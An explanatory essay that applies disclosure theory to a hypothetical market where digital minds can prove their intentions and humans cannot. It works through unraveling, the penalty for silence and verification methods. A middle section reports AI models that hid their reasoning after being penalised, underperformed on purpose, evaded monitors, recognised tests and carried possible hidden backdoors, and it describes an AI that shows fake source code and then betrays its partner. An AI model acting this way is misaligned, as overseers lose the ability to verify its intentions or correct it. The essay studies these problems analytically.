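# Minds that cannot prove their intentions: how silence is judged and what could protect them

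## Why silence counts against those who could have spoken

Disclosure theory studies what people conclude when someone who might hold evidence does not show it. Economists developed it for cases where sellers know the quality of their goods or firms know their own prospects. It may also apply to a hypothetical world in which some digital minds can prove facts about their intentions, while biological humans and some machine architectures cannot.

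Suppose an investor is choosing partners for a risky joint venture. Each partner will hold the others' designs for two years and could sell them at any time. Most applicants are digital minds, and they attach proof that they intend to keep the bargain. One applicant, a human engineer, also intends to keep it and says so in her letter, but she attaches no proof because she has no way to produce any.

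To work out whether the investor would distrust her, by how much, and which protections would help and with what drawbacks, we first need to know what each kind of mind can prove. We then need to know how large the penalty is when the investor is unsure whether evidence exists, and whether others can recognise, fake or choose an inability to prove something. We can check the predictions against experiments and human cases, then compare ways of building trust without proof and rules that would limit the penalty.

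Nobody has tested disclosure theory on minds that can prove their intentions. Its theorems concern sellers, salesmen and firms. There is no direct evidence for applying them to senders that are digital minds or humans who cannot prove an intention.

### Senders, receivers and proof

The engineer is a sender, the mind being judged, and the investor is the receiver, who decides how much to trust the sender. Trustworthiness, written x, is how good a partner the sender would be, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worked examples, senders are spread evenly along that scale, so their average trustworthiness is 0.5.

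Verifiable evidence, or proof, is a message that a sender can give only if it is true. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, build their model on the usual rule for such evidence, which is that the sender can leave things out but cannot lie. A bare assertion, by contrast, can be false. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, contrasts a diamond seller who states a weight, which anyone can check on a scale, with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" is too vague. He adds that where checking is free, buyers would treat a seller who refuses to guarantee his statement as if he had said nothing. The engineer's letter is in the same position because, although it is sincere, a dishonest applicant could have written the same words.

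In the models, a proof reveals x itself. A proof of intention would reveal less, since a partner who means well may still lack skill or later change their mind. The examples below ignore this difference and treat proof of intention as proof of x.

Silence counts against a sender only to the extent that bad senders stay silent more often than good ones. A receiver using Bayesian reasoning starts with how common each type is, considers how often each would stay silent, and shifts belief towards the type that would do so more often. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are honest and 50 are dishonest. If 5 of the honest and 45 of the dishonest show no proof, only 5 of the 50 silent applicants are honest. If 25 of each group show no proof, silence doesn't change the odds that an applicant is honest.

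### How silence comes to mean the worst

When every sender can prove its worth for free and the receiver knows this, good senders never stay silent for long. Suppose five senders are worth 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The receiver knows these values but not which sender has which, and assumes any silent sender is worth the average of those who would stay silent.

If all five senders kept silent, each would get the average, 0.5. The sender worth 0.9 can get more by proving its value, so it discloses. The average of the remaining four is 0.4, so the sender worth 0.7 would now get even less by staying silent. It discloses too, which lowers the average again for those still silent.

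| Still silent | Value of silence | Next to disclose | Its gain from disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | none | 0 |

The sender worth 0.3 proves its score, even though the score is rather low, because the receiver would otherwise take it to be worth 0.1. The last sender does equally well whether it proves its score or stays silent, and the receiver correctly infers its score from silence.

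Economists call this process unraveling. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, wrote that quality certification in labour markets "unravels from the top down", and Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, credit him with the first use of the term. Grossman and Paul Milgrom turned the idea into general theorems in 1981.

The rounds only illustrate the reasoning, since real senders can work through all of them in their heads and disclose at once. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes by Smith, gives a short proof that the value of silence cannot settle above the minimum. Suppose it did. Every silent sender would then have an x no higher than that value, because anyone above it would rather disclose. But the value is also the silent senders' average, and a group's average can equal its upper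 limit only if every member is exactly at that limit. With senders spread evenly from 0 to 1, the value of silence halves at each round, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, and ends at zero.

Vague statements do not help. In Grossman's example, a seller has boxes that each hold from zero to 100 apples. If he says that a box contains at least six, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because he would have said seven if it held seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Grossman's seller is a monopolist, so the pressure to disclose comes from the buyers' reasoning. The engineer can therefore face the same pressure even without rival applicants who have better paperwork.

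Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who may conceal data but cannot misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything relevant. In Milgrom's proof, the salesman can always show all his data, so he never has to accept a lower estimate than they justify. A buyer who reasons correctly is also right on average, so if no estimate is too low, none can be too high.

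### What the argument assumes

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unraveling and call them often strong. Put in terms of senders and receivers, they are these:

- Senders differ along a single, well-defined scale of quality.
- Each sender knows its own x completely, and the receiver does not.
- Proof costs nothing.
- Senders do not compete strategically with one another.
- The receiver values any increase in x.
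- All receivers have the same tastes.
- Receivers form correct expectations about silent senders.
- Everybody knows how x varies across the population.

Several of these assumptions look doubtful in the joint venture. Loyalty and skill are separate qualities, and the engineer may not fully know how she would respond to a large enough bribe. The investor may also be less attentive than the theory requires. Dranove and Jin note that low-quality sellers can stay hidden when buyers overlook the available information or draw naive conclusions from its absence. Similar naivety in the investor would help the engineer.

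The argument also holds only if the sender benefits when the receiver thinks well of them. Ali and colleagues show how this can fail when a buyer faces a monopolist. If she proves exactly how much she values a good, the monopolist can charge her that much, so she gains nothing from full disclosure. In the venture, an investor with proof that a partner will never walk away might offer that partner worse terms, so even a perfectly loyal sender might prefer to leave some doubt. A sender may also be unsure which answer would please the receiver. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses non-disclosure in that situation.

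For the engineer, though, the most important assumption is that the receiver knows the sender has evidence. Grossman mentions in passing that the buyers know the seller knows how many apples are in the box. Milgrom is more explicit. In his model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can detect concealment. He suggests that the amount of data could instead be random and impossible to verify, but he doesn't explore that case.

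Later economists did explore it. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, finds a common theme in their results: unraveling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that it has none. Both conditions matter. If the engineer could show that she had no proof to give, the investor would have no reason to read her silence as concealment.

Ronald Dye's 1985 model, the best known of this kind, concerns managers who may be uninformed. It does not obviously fit the engineer, who knows her own intentions. Smith makes it fit by pointing out that the silent manager could equally be informed but unable to credibly convey what he knows.

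### Who might be silent, and why it matters which

Once the investor doubts that every applicant has a proof, a missing attachment can have several explanations. The engineer is unable to prove her x, however high it is. One digital mind may have generated its proof, seen a poor result and left it out. Another may have excellent intentions but refuse on privacy grounds, because the proof would expose its dealings with earlier clients. Both digital minds are withholding senders, since each could prove its x and chooses not to, but only the first is hiding bad news.

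*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) covers these cases with one rule. Each sender has a private cost of disclosure, c, which the receiver cannot observe while the sender stays silent. A sender worth x discloses when x minus c is at least t, the value that the receiver assigns to silence. Suppose t is 0.4. If disclosure is free, a sender worth 0.6 discloses and one worth 0.3 stays silent. If disclosure costs 0.3, the sender worth 0.6 would be left with only 0.3 after disclosing, so it stays silent, and only senders worth at least 0.7 disclose. An infinite cost means the sender is unable to disclose, so even one worth 0.95 stays silent. Reading the middle case as privacy is an application of the model. The costs the paper mentions include verification, litigation and harm from competitors.

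Privacy keeps a good sender silent only when proving its trustworthiness would also reveal something else. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives an example in which a sender has high or low quality and a second trait, A or B, that is unrelated to quality but harmful to reveal. A high-quality sender gets 1 by proving its quality alone and about 0.71 if every sender stays silent. The paper's criterion for a credible outcome predicts that high-quality senders will prove their quality and keep the other trait private. If the only available proof revealed both traits, however, a high-quality sender would get −1 by using it. Every sender would then prefer silence, so silence would not be evidence of low quality.

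If the receiver assumes that proof is free and that refusal means guilt, the option to prove something can become an obligation. Ali and colleagues describe the worry that people who may show genetic test results to an insurer could be compelled to do so. They connect it with the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars American health insurers from basing contracts on such tests.

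It matters to the investor which sort of silence he faces, because the right estimate differs in each case. If none of the five senders could prove anything and the investor knew it, a silent sender would be worth the average, 0.5. If all of them could prove their worth without losing anything, a silent sender would be worth 0.1. Now suppose that each proof means giving up privacy the sender values at 0.25. The last column of the table shows that the senders worth 0.9 and 0.7 would still gain more than 0.25 by disclosing, but the sender worth 0.5 would gain only 0.2. The process therefore stops with three senders silent and silence worth 0.3.

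The engineer's letter would be the same in all three situations, but her standing would move between 0.1 and 0.5 depending only on what the investor believes she could have attached. If he wrongly believes she holds a free proof, he will prefer a digital mind with a proven x of 0.3 to a human whose expected x is 0.5. He would be turning down the better partner on average, which hurts them both. If he instead mistakes a sender worth 0.1 for one that is unable to provide proof, he will overrate it by 0.4.

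His best next step also depends on the reason for the silence. If the sender is hiding something, pressing for proof may bring it out. If the sender is guarding its privacy, it may be willing to give a narrower proof. Neither approach helps the engineer, who needs some other way to give assurance.

If the investor cannot tell these senders apart, he has to give them all the same value. Milgrom's result depended on every sender being able to secure its own x by disclosing, which an unable sender cannot do. The investor's estimates must still be right on average, so whatever hiding senders gain when he overrates them, other silent senders lose by being underrated.

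## Establishing what each kind of mind can prove

Suppose a digital applicant to the joint venture attaches a file headed "proof of good intentions". The file contains a signed record from a computer chip that identifies the program the applicant was running. Even if the record is genuine, the investor can't learn from it whether the applicant means to keep the bargain. So before he compares this applicant with the silent engineer, he should write down exactly what the evidence would prove, who can check it, and what he still wouldn't know if the check succeeded.

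### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Let P stand for the behaviour that the investor wants, which here is that a partner never sells the others' designs. An applicant might offer evidence for any of four claims:

- This code ran: a particular program produced a particular answer.
- This code has property P: the program will not sell the designs, whatever situation it meets.
- This system intends P now: the applicant itself means to keep the designs private.
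- It will still intend P later: the applicant will go on meaning it for the full two years.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A program with no connection to the outside world has property P even if it wants to sell. A well-meaning program may lack property P because a thief can trick it into handing over the files. An applicant that now intends to keep the bargain may change its mind in month 20, when a competitor makes an offer.

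Since the investor cares about conduct, a proof that a program cannot sell the designs might be more useful to him than a proof that it doesn't want to. But someone has to state property P precisely before anyone can prove it. "Never sends these files outside this network" is precise, but "keeps the bargain in good faith" is much harder to specify because it also rules out dropping hints to a competitor or reusing an idea in another product. An applicant could honestly prove the narrow version without addressing most of what worries the investor.

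He also has to ask who can do the checking. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that even if the experts who built an AI can verify that it is trustworthy, the public may still not believe it. They suggest that non-experts could rely on chains of trust, in which each person trusts some authority that can do the check. If the investor relies on an auditor, the proof is only as good as his reasons for trusting the auditor. To him, an applicant whose proof only its own maker can check is not much better placed than the engineer with her letter.

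### What the technical methods establish

Hardware attestation produces the chip's signed record. As a program loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that would almost certainly differ if anyone had altered the program. The chip then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The investor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program he expected. If they match, and if nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the chip, he knows which program started on that machine, but not what it will do.

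A zero-knowledge proof can establish something similar without revealing the program. *Proof of Collusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a way to convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. To prove that a model ran, the applicant first publishes a sealed fingerprint of its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The applicant then proves that a given answer came from running the sealed model on a given question. The investor never sees the weights, and he relies on mathematics instead of the chip manufacturer he would have to trust with attestation.

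In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list this kind of "proof of inference" among the tools for monitoring AI systems while protecting privacy. They want such tools partly because a company might claim to run one agent while running another. An applicant that stays silent only to protect its earlier clients could use the same approach to prove one fact without opening all its records.

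Cryptography can also make a proof of property P shorter and more private, but somebody has to find the proof first. *Proof of Collusion* imagines each AI analysing its own network and producing a formal proof that it will keep its commitments. The proof would probably be enormous, so the AI would convert it into a format that lets others verify it with high confidence by checking a few random bits. It could then add a zero-knowledge layer to hide the details. The post concedes that the formal verification of neural networks, on which all of this depends, is underdeveloped, and that its own arguments are not watertight.

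Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, comes closest to showing that a system intends P now. To show this, researchers would have to identify the internal pattern that amounts to an intention to keep the bargain, then show that nothing else in the system can override it. The second step may be harder. *Proof of Collusion* warns that an AI could hide a backdoor in its own code, a behaviour that appears only under rare conditions and that no feasible amount of computing would uncover.

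Bostrom and Shulman discuss a related problem for "treaty bots", AIs that would enforce an agreement between rivals. The rivals could build the bot together, but the less skilled party might miss a flaw the other had planted. Or the less skilled party could design the bot and the other could inspect it, which works only if the less skilled party can design a good enough bot. In the venture, the investor might similarly supply a program for handling the designs and ask each applicant to inspect it. He would then need to know less about the applicants' own minds.

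Repeated simulation requires no understanding of what happens inside the system. As Hammond and colleagues explain, anyone who has the code can run it many times on different inputs and see what it does. If a digital mind would sell the designs in 1% of the situations that the investor simulates, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests. A clean record is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

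That figure covers only situations like the ones he tested. If the mind sells only when it receives a particular password, random tests will almost never find the behaviour. If it can tell a test from a real deal, it can behave well in all 300 tests and badly afterwards. Even so, the engineer cannot offer comparable evidence. The investor could interview her repeatedly, but she would remember the earlier interviews, whereas he can reset a digital mind to the same state before every run.

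None of these methods guarantees much about the distant future. A proof about a program holds only while that program runs unchanged, so the investor would need fresh attestations throughout the two years. If the applicant learns from experience, its code or memory will change and it may have to prove property P again. Bostrom and Shulman note that electronic interventions could directly reprogram a digital mind's goals. As a safeguard, they suggest letting an earlier saved copy of the mind approve or veto later changes. Editing a mind could make its promises more or less stable, depending on who controls the edits.

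### When the proof is about a different program

Even if the investor receives a flawless cryptographic proof that a certain program will keep the bargain, he still has to know that this program is the applicant. Nisan Stiennon raised this problem in a comment that *Proof of Collusion* reproduces.

In Stiennon's example, an AI writes a program that cooperates if and only if the other party cooperates. It shows the other party the program, claims that this is its own source code, and asks for cooperation. The other party reads the code, finds it trustworthy and cooperates. The AI then betrays it. The other party was right about the program, but the AI was running different code. In Stiennon's terms, an agent A1 has proved that it possesses an agent A2 with certain properties, but cooperation also requires proof that A1 and A2 are the same agent.

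He thinks a combination of physical and mathematical checks could supply it. A secure enclave is a part of a chip where outside software cannot read or alter what is running. Secure boot stops the machine from starting software that lacks an approved signature. Audits of chip factories and checkable proofs about the chips' designs would show that the hardware does what its makers claim. Each check blocks a way to cheat the others. For example, an enclave is no help if the factory built in a way around it.

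Even this may not be enough for the joint venture. An applicant could use an honest, fully attested program to sign the agreement and answer the investor's questions, while running a second program elsewhere that also receives the designs. The investor therefore needs evidence about every system that can access the designs, not only the one that negotiates.

Humans have an advantage here because the engineer has only one brain, so the person who signs the agreement is the same person who will be tempted to break it. She could let a verifiable program act for her, but the proof would then cover only the program.

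### How far the methods had come by late 2026

Hammond and colleagues reported in 2025 that mutual transparency, in which agents read and understand one another's code, had "yet to find practical applications". Theorists had shown that running another agent's code before dealing with it can reduce the losses caused by mistrust, but researchers had not yet studied this with strategic agents in the real world.

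Developers could read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out in ordinary language before it answers. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) described models that stated their plans openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack" when they were about to subvert a task. A second model could read this reasoning and flag the misbehaviour. But when OpenAI penalised models for such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent.

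That result should make the investor wary of choosing partners for their clean written reasoning. If he did, their developers would have a motive to train for it, and it would come to resemble the engineer's letter. Like the letter, a chain of thought isn't proof, though it can be useful evidence.

Researchers knew of this weakness. Crouse (2025), in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*, reported on a position paper in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions saw no guarantee that the current visibility would last. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed a way to measure this visibility and cautioned that changes in training, or larger systems alone, might erode it.

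By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes slipped past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

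OpenAI noted that the findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign that Astra hid coded messages in innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. A model can therefore behave better than its predecessor while outsiders become less able to confirm it, which matters for the investor's choice of applicant.

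The decline continued in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The newer model also showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising when it is being tested). This awareness undermines repeated simulation, which depends on the mind treating a test as it would a real deal.

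Future designs may leave even less written reasoning to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, an architecture that passes information through the same layers several times and so can do more of its work before it produces any text. The safety experts Fortune quoted were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until humans could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Such a mind would be digital but still unable to show its intentions, because of a design its developer chose.

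### Whether digital minds will find it cheap to verify one another

These results describe current systems, while the venture is set in a hypothetical future. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai thinks AIs will likely coordinate much more easily than humans do. For example, two AIs might combine their utility functions (the rules by which they rank outcomes) and become a single agent that pursues the combined goal.

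Dai argues that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves. This is his answer to Robin Hanson, who had hoped that humans could live safely among far more capable robots if both groups relied on the same laws to keep the peace. Dai also worries that AIs that let humans shut them down or change them might lose out to competitors, because they could not merge with AIs that refuse human control.

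Merging seems to require easy verification, but Dai does not argue in the post that verification will be easy. The identity problem arises again here with higher stakes, because if one party lied about its utility function or secretly kept a copy of itself out of the merger, the other would have given up its independence for nothing.

Sceptics doubt that AIs will have explicit utility functions to merge. They think having another AI's source code would be like having another person's MRI scans, which contain the information but don't yet let anyone read an intention from it. They also doubt that running a copy of another AI would reveal its intentions, since building a simulation that the copy takes for reality may be as hard for an AI as for a human.

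People who think AIs could coordinate easily can argue that two AIs wouldn't need to read each other's existing minds, because they could jointly build a successor with values both accept. A mind designed to be understood might be far easier to understand than a brain or a present-day neural network, and designers would have good reason to build such minds if partners preferred them. A sceptic can respond that an AI may still choose which code to show, and that a mind that always reveals its true code may be easy to exploit.

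The comparison with brain scans seems to understate how much access researchers have to digital minds. Nobody can copy a person exactly, reset her and run her 300 times, so researchers can already test digital minds in ways they can't test humans. But the comparison seems right about understanding, because nobody can yet infer a mind's intentions from its code, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't suggest that this problem will go away as models become more capable. The main question is whether designers can make minds readable without giving up too much ability, and neither side has answered it.

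The engineer's silence will stand out if most digital minds can easily verify one another's intentions, because she will be one of the few applicants without proof. If reading a digital mind stays as hard as reading a brain, most of her rivals will be silent about their intentions too.

### What a human can show

Human intentions may not stay private forever. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will eventually be able to inspect and engineer the motivations of AIs "or of humans, using biotech and other means". They give no date or method, and offer all their propositions tentatively. They also expect neurological technologies that give fairly fine control over human motivation. These could weaken the evidence from inspection, because someone could alter the engineer's loyalties after a scan had confirmed them.

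The nearest thing to such an inspection is brain-based lie detection, which looks for patterns of brain activity that accompany lying. Its results would be probabilistic. Suppose a scanner correctly classifies 90% of both honest people and liars, and 90 of 100 applicants are honest. It would flag 9 of the 10 liars, but also 9 of the 90 honest applicants, so half the people it flagged would be honest.

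Any claim of 90% accuracy would also have to hold for people who have a lot to gain from lying and time to practise. Volunteers who tell harmless lies in a laboratory are a poor guide to how well a scanner would work on such people. Even a perfect scanner would establish only what the engineer intends during the scan. The engineer example assumes that no scanner is reliable enough for the investor to accept.

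In the meantime, people rely on less direct evidence. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) uses the term "mental proof" for observable actions that certify facts about the mind of the person who performs them. These actions are weaker than proof as disclosure theory defines it, because a sufficiently determined liar could perform them too. They persuade because pretending usually requires too great a sacrifice or is too difficult.

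Some mental proofs depend on effort. If an action takes more effort than it would be worth to an insincere person, only sincere people will do it. Other proofs depend on knowledge, because some things are very hard to do without understanding the subject. The idea comes from cryptography, where a good protocol must always let an honest prover convince the verifier and give a dishonest prover almost no chance of doing so.

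Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the example of a sincere apology. Someone who has hurt a friend has to show that it won't happen again, just when the friend has least reason to believe it. A good apology identifies who hurt whom, describes the incident in detail, recognises the harm and accepts that the behaviour broke a norm. It is evidence of knowledge, because it requires understanding what the friend needs and how the incident affected them. It is also evidence that the person apologising values the friendship, because working this out takes time and thought. A heartfelt apology for the wrong thing fails, and so does an accurate one that seems to have taken no effort.

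An example with made-up numbers shows how effort works as a signal. Suppose a proper apology takes 6 units of effort, and forgiveness is worth 10 to someone who wants the friendship to last and 4 to someone who doesn't much care. The first person would gain 4 by apologising and the second would lose 2, so only the first apologises. If AI can write an equally good apology for 1 unit of effort, both people gain by sending one, and the friend can no longer tell from an apology which kind of person sent it.

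The damage depends on how AI changes the effort required. If a convincing letter to the investor takes an honest applicant 6 units of effort and a dishonest one 14, only honest applicants will write it when a place in the venture is worth between 6 and 14 units. If AI halves the effort for both, to 3 and 7, this still holds when a place is worth between 3 and 7, but a place worth 10 now attracts dishonest applicants too. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the general point that a signal weakened this way can support only smaller rewards. Effort will therefore stop working as proof of honesty first where the stakes are high, as in a partnership that gives each member the others' designs.

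They also cite experiments by Glikson and Asscher, who found that people judged an apology less sincere, and were less likely to forgive, when its writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling or grammar had no such effect. These readers knew how the writer had used AI, but the investor usually won't, so he may discount every well-written letter, including the one the engineer wrote herself.

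AI could therefore hurt the engineer by letting some of her rivals prove their intentions and by making her own evidence easier to fake. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the harm to fall mainly on people outside trusted networks and formal institutions, because those inside have other reasons to believe one another.

The table shows what each kind of mind could offer the investor. A readable digital mind, which is hypothetical, is one whose intentions a qualified outsider could read from its code and internal activity. An opaque digital mind is one whose code outsiders can run but not understand.

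| Claim | Human | Readable digital mind | Opaque digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| This code ran | Does not apply, though it is easy to establish who is acting | Provable by attestation or a proof of inference, if the evidence covers the system that acts | Provable in the same way |
| This code has property P | Does not apply; nobody can reset a person and test her again | Provable if someone can state P exactly and verify the network | Not provable; repeated tests give an estimate for similar situations |
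| This system intends P now | Not provable; effort and knowledge give evidence that AI makes easier to fake | Provable if interpretability can rule out hidden backdoors | Not provable; written reasoning gives evidence that the mind may be able to control |
| It will still intend P later | Not provable | Provable only while checks confirm that nobody has changed its code or goals | Not provable; checks can show only that the code is the same |

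## Calculating the penalty when evidence may not exist

If the investor reads the applications without names, he may know what each kind of mind can prove but not which kind wrote each application. How far he should mark down an application with no proof attached then depends on how many of the applicants he thinks had none to attach.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the similar puzzle of why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change a firm's price but not its future earnings. In his best-known answer, the manager may not have the information, and investors cannot tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding bad news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, derived an equation for the firm's price when its manager stays silent. Both papers are about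 firms, so the joint venture is an application of their model.

### Where unraveling stops

With probability q, a sender has no proof of its trustworthiness, x. A sender with proof can show it, without losing anything by it, or stay silent. The receiver knows q and how x is distributed among senders, but cannot tell why a particular sender is silent, so it assigns every silent sender the same value, t, which is the average x of all silent senders.

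In an example with 120 applicants, 30 are unable to disclose x and 90 are able, and x runs evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. If the investor valued silence at 0.5, the 45 able applicants below 0.5 would withhold. They average 0.25 and the unable applicants average 0.5, so the 75 silent applicants would average 0.35. If the investor then valued silence at 0.35, the able applicants between 0.35 and 0.5 would do better by disclosing. About 32 able applicants would still withhold, and the average among silent applicants would fall again, to 0.334.

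The process then nearly stops, settling at one third. There, 30 able senders with an average value of one sixth withhold, alongside 30 unable senders with an average of one half. The average of all 60 is one third, so an able sender worth exactly one third gains nothing by switching. In full unraveling, the best senders keep leaving the silent group until only the worst remain, but here the unable senders cannot leave, however good they are, so they keep the average up.

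As Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012) point out in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, one third is also the lowest value silence could have under any cutoff the able senders might use. For instance, if able senders withheld only below 0.2, 18 of them would be silent with an average of 0.1, and silence would be worth 0.35. The engineer's letter would then be worth slightly more. But able senders between 0.2 and 0.35 would see that they could do better with silence than with proof, and by going silent they would lower the average again.

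### The general equation

To find t for any q, let F(x) be the share of able senders whose trustworthiness is x or lower, let μ be the average of the unable senders, and let m be the average of the able senders who withhold. Out of all senders, a share q is unable and a share (1 − q)F(t) withholds. The average of the silent group is therefore:

t = [qμ + (1 − q)F(t)m] ÷ [q + (1 − q)F(t)]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the terms for each group gives:

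q(μ − t) = (1 − q)F(t)(t − m)

The last part, F(t)(t − m), adds up how far each withholding sender falls short of t. The area under F between the lowest x and t measures the same thing, because a sender worth x counts towards F at every level from x up to t, which is a distance of t − x. So the condition becomes:

q(μ − t) = (1 − q)∫F(x)dx, with the integral running from the lowest x to t

Smith proves that this equation has exactly one solution, because as t rises from the lowest x to μ, the left side falls to zero and the right side rises from zero. The solution lies between the lowest x and μ, so silence is always worth less than the average unable sender and more than the worst able one.

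When x runs evenly from 0 to 1, F(x) is simply x and the area under it is t²/2. With μ at 0.5, the condition is q(0.5 − t) = (1 − q)t²/2. Rearranged, this is the quadratic equation (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0, and its positive solution simplifies to:

t = √q ÷ (1 + √q)

| Share unable, q | Silence value, t | Penalty, 0.5 − t | Unable share of silent senders | Total loss of the unable, per sender in the population |
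|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 90% | 0.021 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 50% | 0.042 |
| 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 20% | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 10% | 0.004 |

The penalty for each unable sender grows as more senders become able to prove their claims. When 81% of senders are unable, nine in ten silent senders are silent because they have no evidence, so the penalty for silence is small. When only 1% are unable, withholding senders outnumber them nine to one. The engineer is the same in the first row and the last, but her letter loses about four fifths of its value because more of the other applicants can prove their claims.

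The easiest mistake to make with disclosure theory is to assume full unraveling whenever some senders have proof. Full unraveling would put the value of silence, t, at zero and the penalty at 0.5. At q = 0.25 the true penalty is 0.17, so the mistake would overstate it threefold, and an investor who made it would turn away silent applicants he should value at 0.33. Even at q = 0.01, t is 0.09, because it depends on the square root of q and so falls slowly. For t to drop to 0.01, only about one sender in 10,000 could lack proof.

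### Who gains what the unable lose

In the example of 120 applicants, the investor values both the 30 unable senders and the 30 withholding senders at one third. The unable senders are worth 0.5 on average, so as a group they lose 5 units of value. The withholding senders are worth one sixth on average, so as a group they gain 5 units. Spread over all 120 applicants, the loss and the gain are each 0.042 per applicant.

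The total loss of the unable senders equals the total gain of the withholding senders at every q, because these are the left and right sides of the general equation. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski likewise read the equation as a downgrade that balances an expected upgrade. They also compare the right side to the price of a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price even if it turns out to be worth less. An able sender has such a right because it can always accept t instead of revealing a lower x. The unable senders, who cannot use this right, lose what the withholding senders gain from it.

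These figures are group averages. An unable sender worth 0.1 gains from being grouped with better silent senders, while one worth 0.9 receives 0.57 less than it is worth.

If the investor pays each partner what he thinks they are worth, he breaks even, because he overpays the withholding senders by exactly as much as he underpays the unable ones. He would therefore have little financial reason to look for a fairer rule, even if he knew that half of the silent applicants had nothing to hide.

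The total loss is greatest, at 0.045 per sender, when about 38% of senders are unable. As that share falls, the total shrinks because fewer people bear the penalty. At q = 0.01 it is a tenth of what it was at q = 0.25, although each unable sender loses about two and a half times as much. Someone who looked only at the total might conclude that the problem was going away when it was getting worse for the people who still had it.

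Outsiders can sometimes identify later which senders were withholding information. Jung and Kwon note that after investors learn bad news about a firm from another source, the manager may release information showing that things are not quite so bad. The manager must have had that information all along. Suppose a rumour about leaked designs leads the investor to cut his estimate of silent applicants from 0.33 to 0.2. A digital mind worth 0.28, which had chosen to stay silent, would now prove its x. The engineer could not do the same, so applicants who are unable to prove their x would make up a larger share of those still silent.

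### When the investor must say yes or no

So far the investor has given each applicant a value on a continuous scale, as he might when setting the size of a partner's share. But admission to the venture may be all or nothing. Suppose he accepts only applicants whose expected trustworthiness is at least 0.4, and applicants at or above 0.4 who have proof always show it.

The silent group then consists of all the unable senders, who average 0.5, and the able senders below 0.4, who average 0.2. Weighted by group size, the unable senders' average exceeds 0.4 by q × 0.1, and the withholding senders' average falls short of it by (1 − q) × 0.4 × 0.2. The combined average reaches 0.4 only if the excess is at least as large as the shortfall, which requires q to be at least 4/9.

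If slightly more than 4/9 of senders are unable, the investor accepts every silent applicant. If the share is slightly lower, he refuses them all, even though the unable still average 0.5 and 60% of them are individually good enough. With a yes-or-no decision, this small change in q takes the engineer from full membership to none, whereas on the continuous scale it would barely have changed her value.

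The investor's refusal is reasonable. At q = 0.25, the silent group consists of 30 unable applicants and 36 able ones below 0.4, and its average is about 0.34. By refusing them all, he gives up 30 partners who average 0.1 above his bar but avoids 36 who average 0.2 below it.

There is also a second equilibrium, in which everyone stays silent and the investor accepts everyone. Applicants are worth 0.5 on average, which is enough for the investor to accept them. A digital mind worth 0.9 gains nothing by proving it, because the investor accepts it anyway. This outcome is possible at any q, even if every applicant has a proof. It cannot arise on the continuous scale, where a sender worth 0.9 always gets more by showing its proof than by staying silent and being valued at the average.

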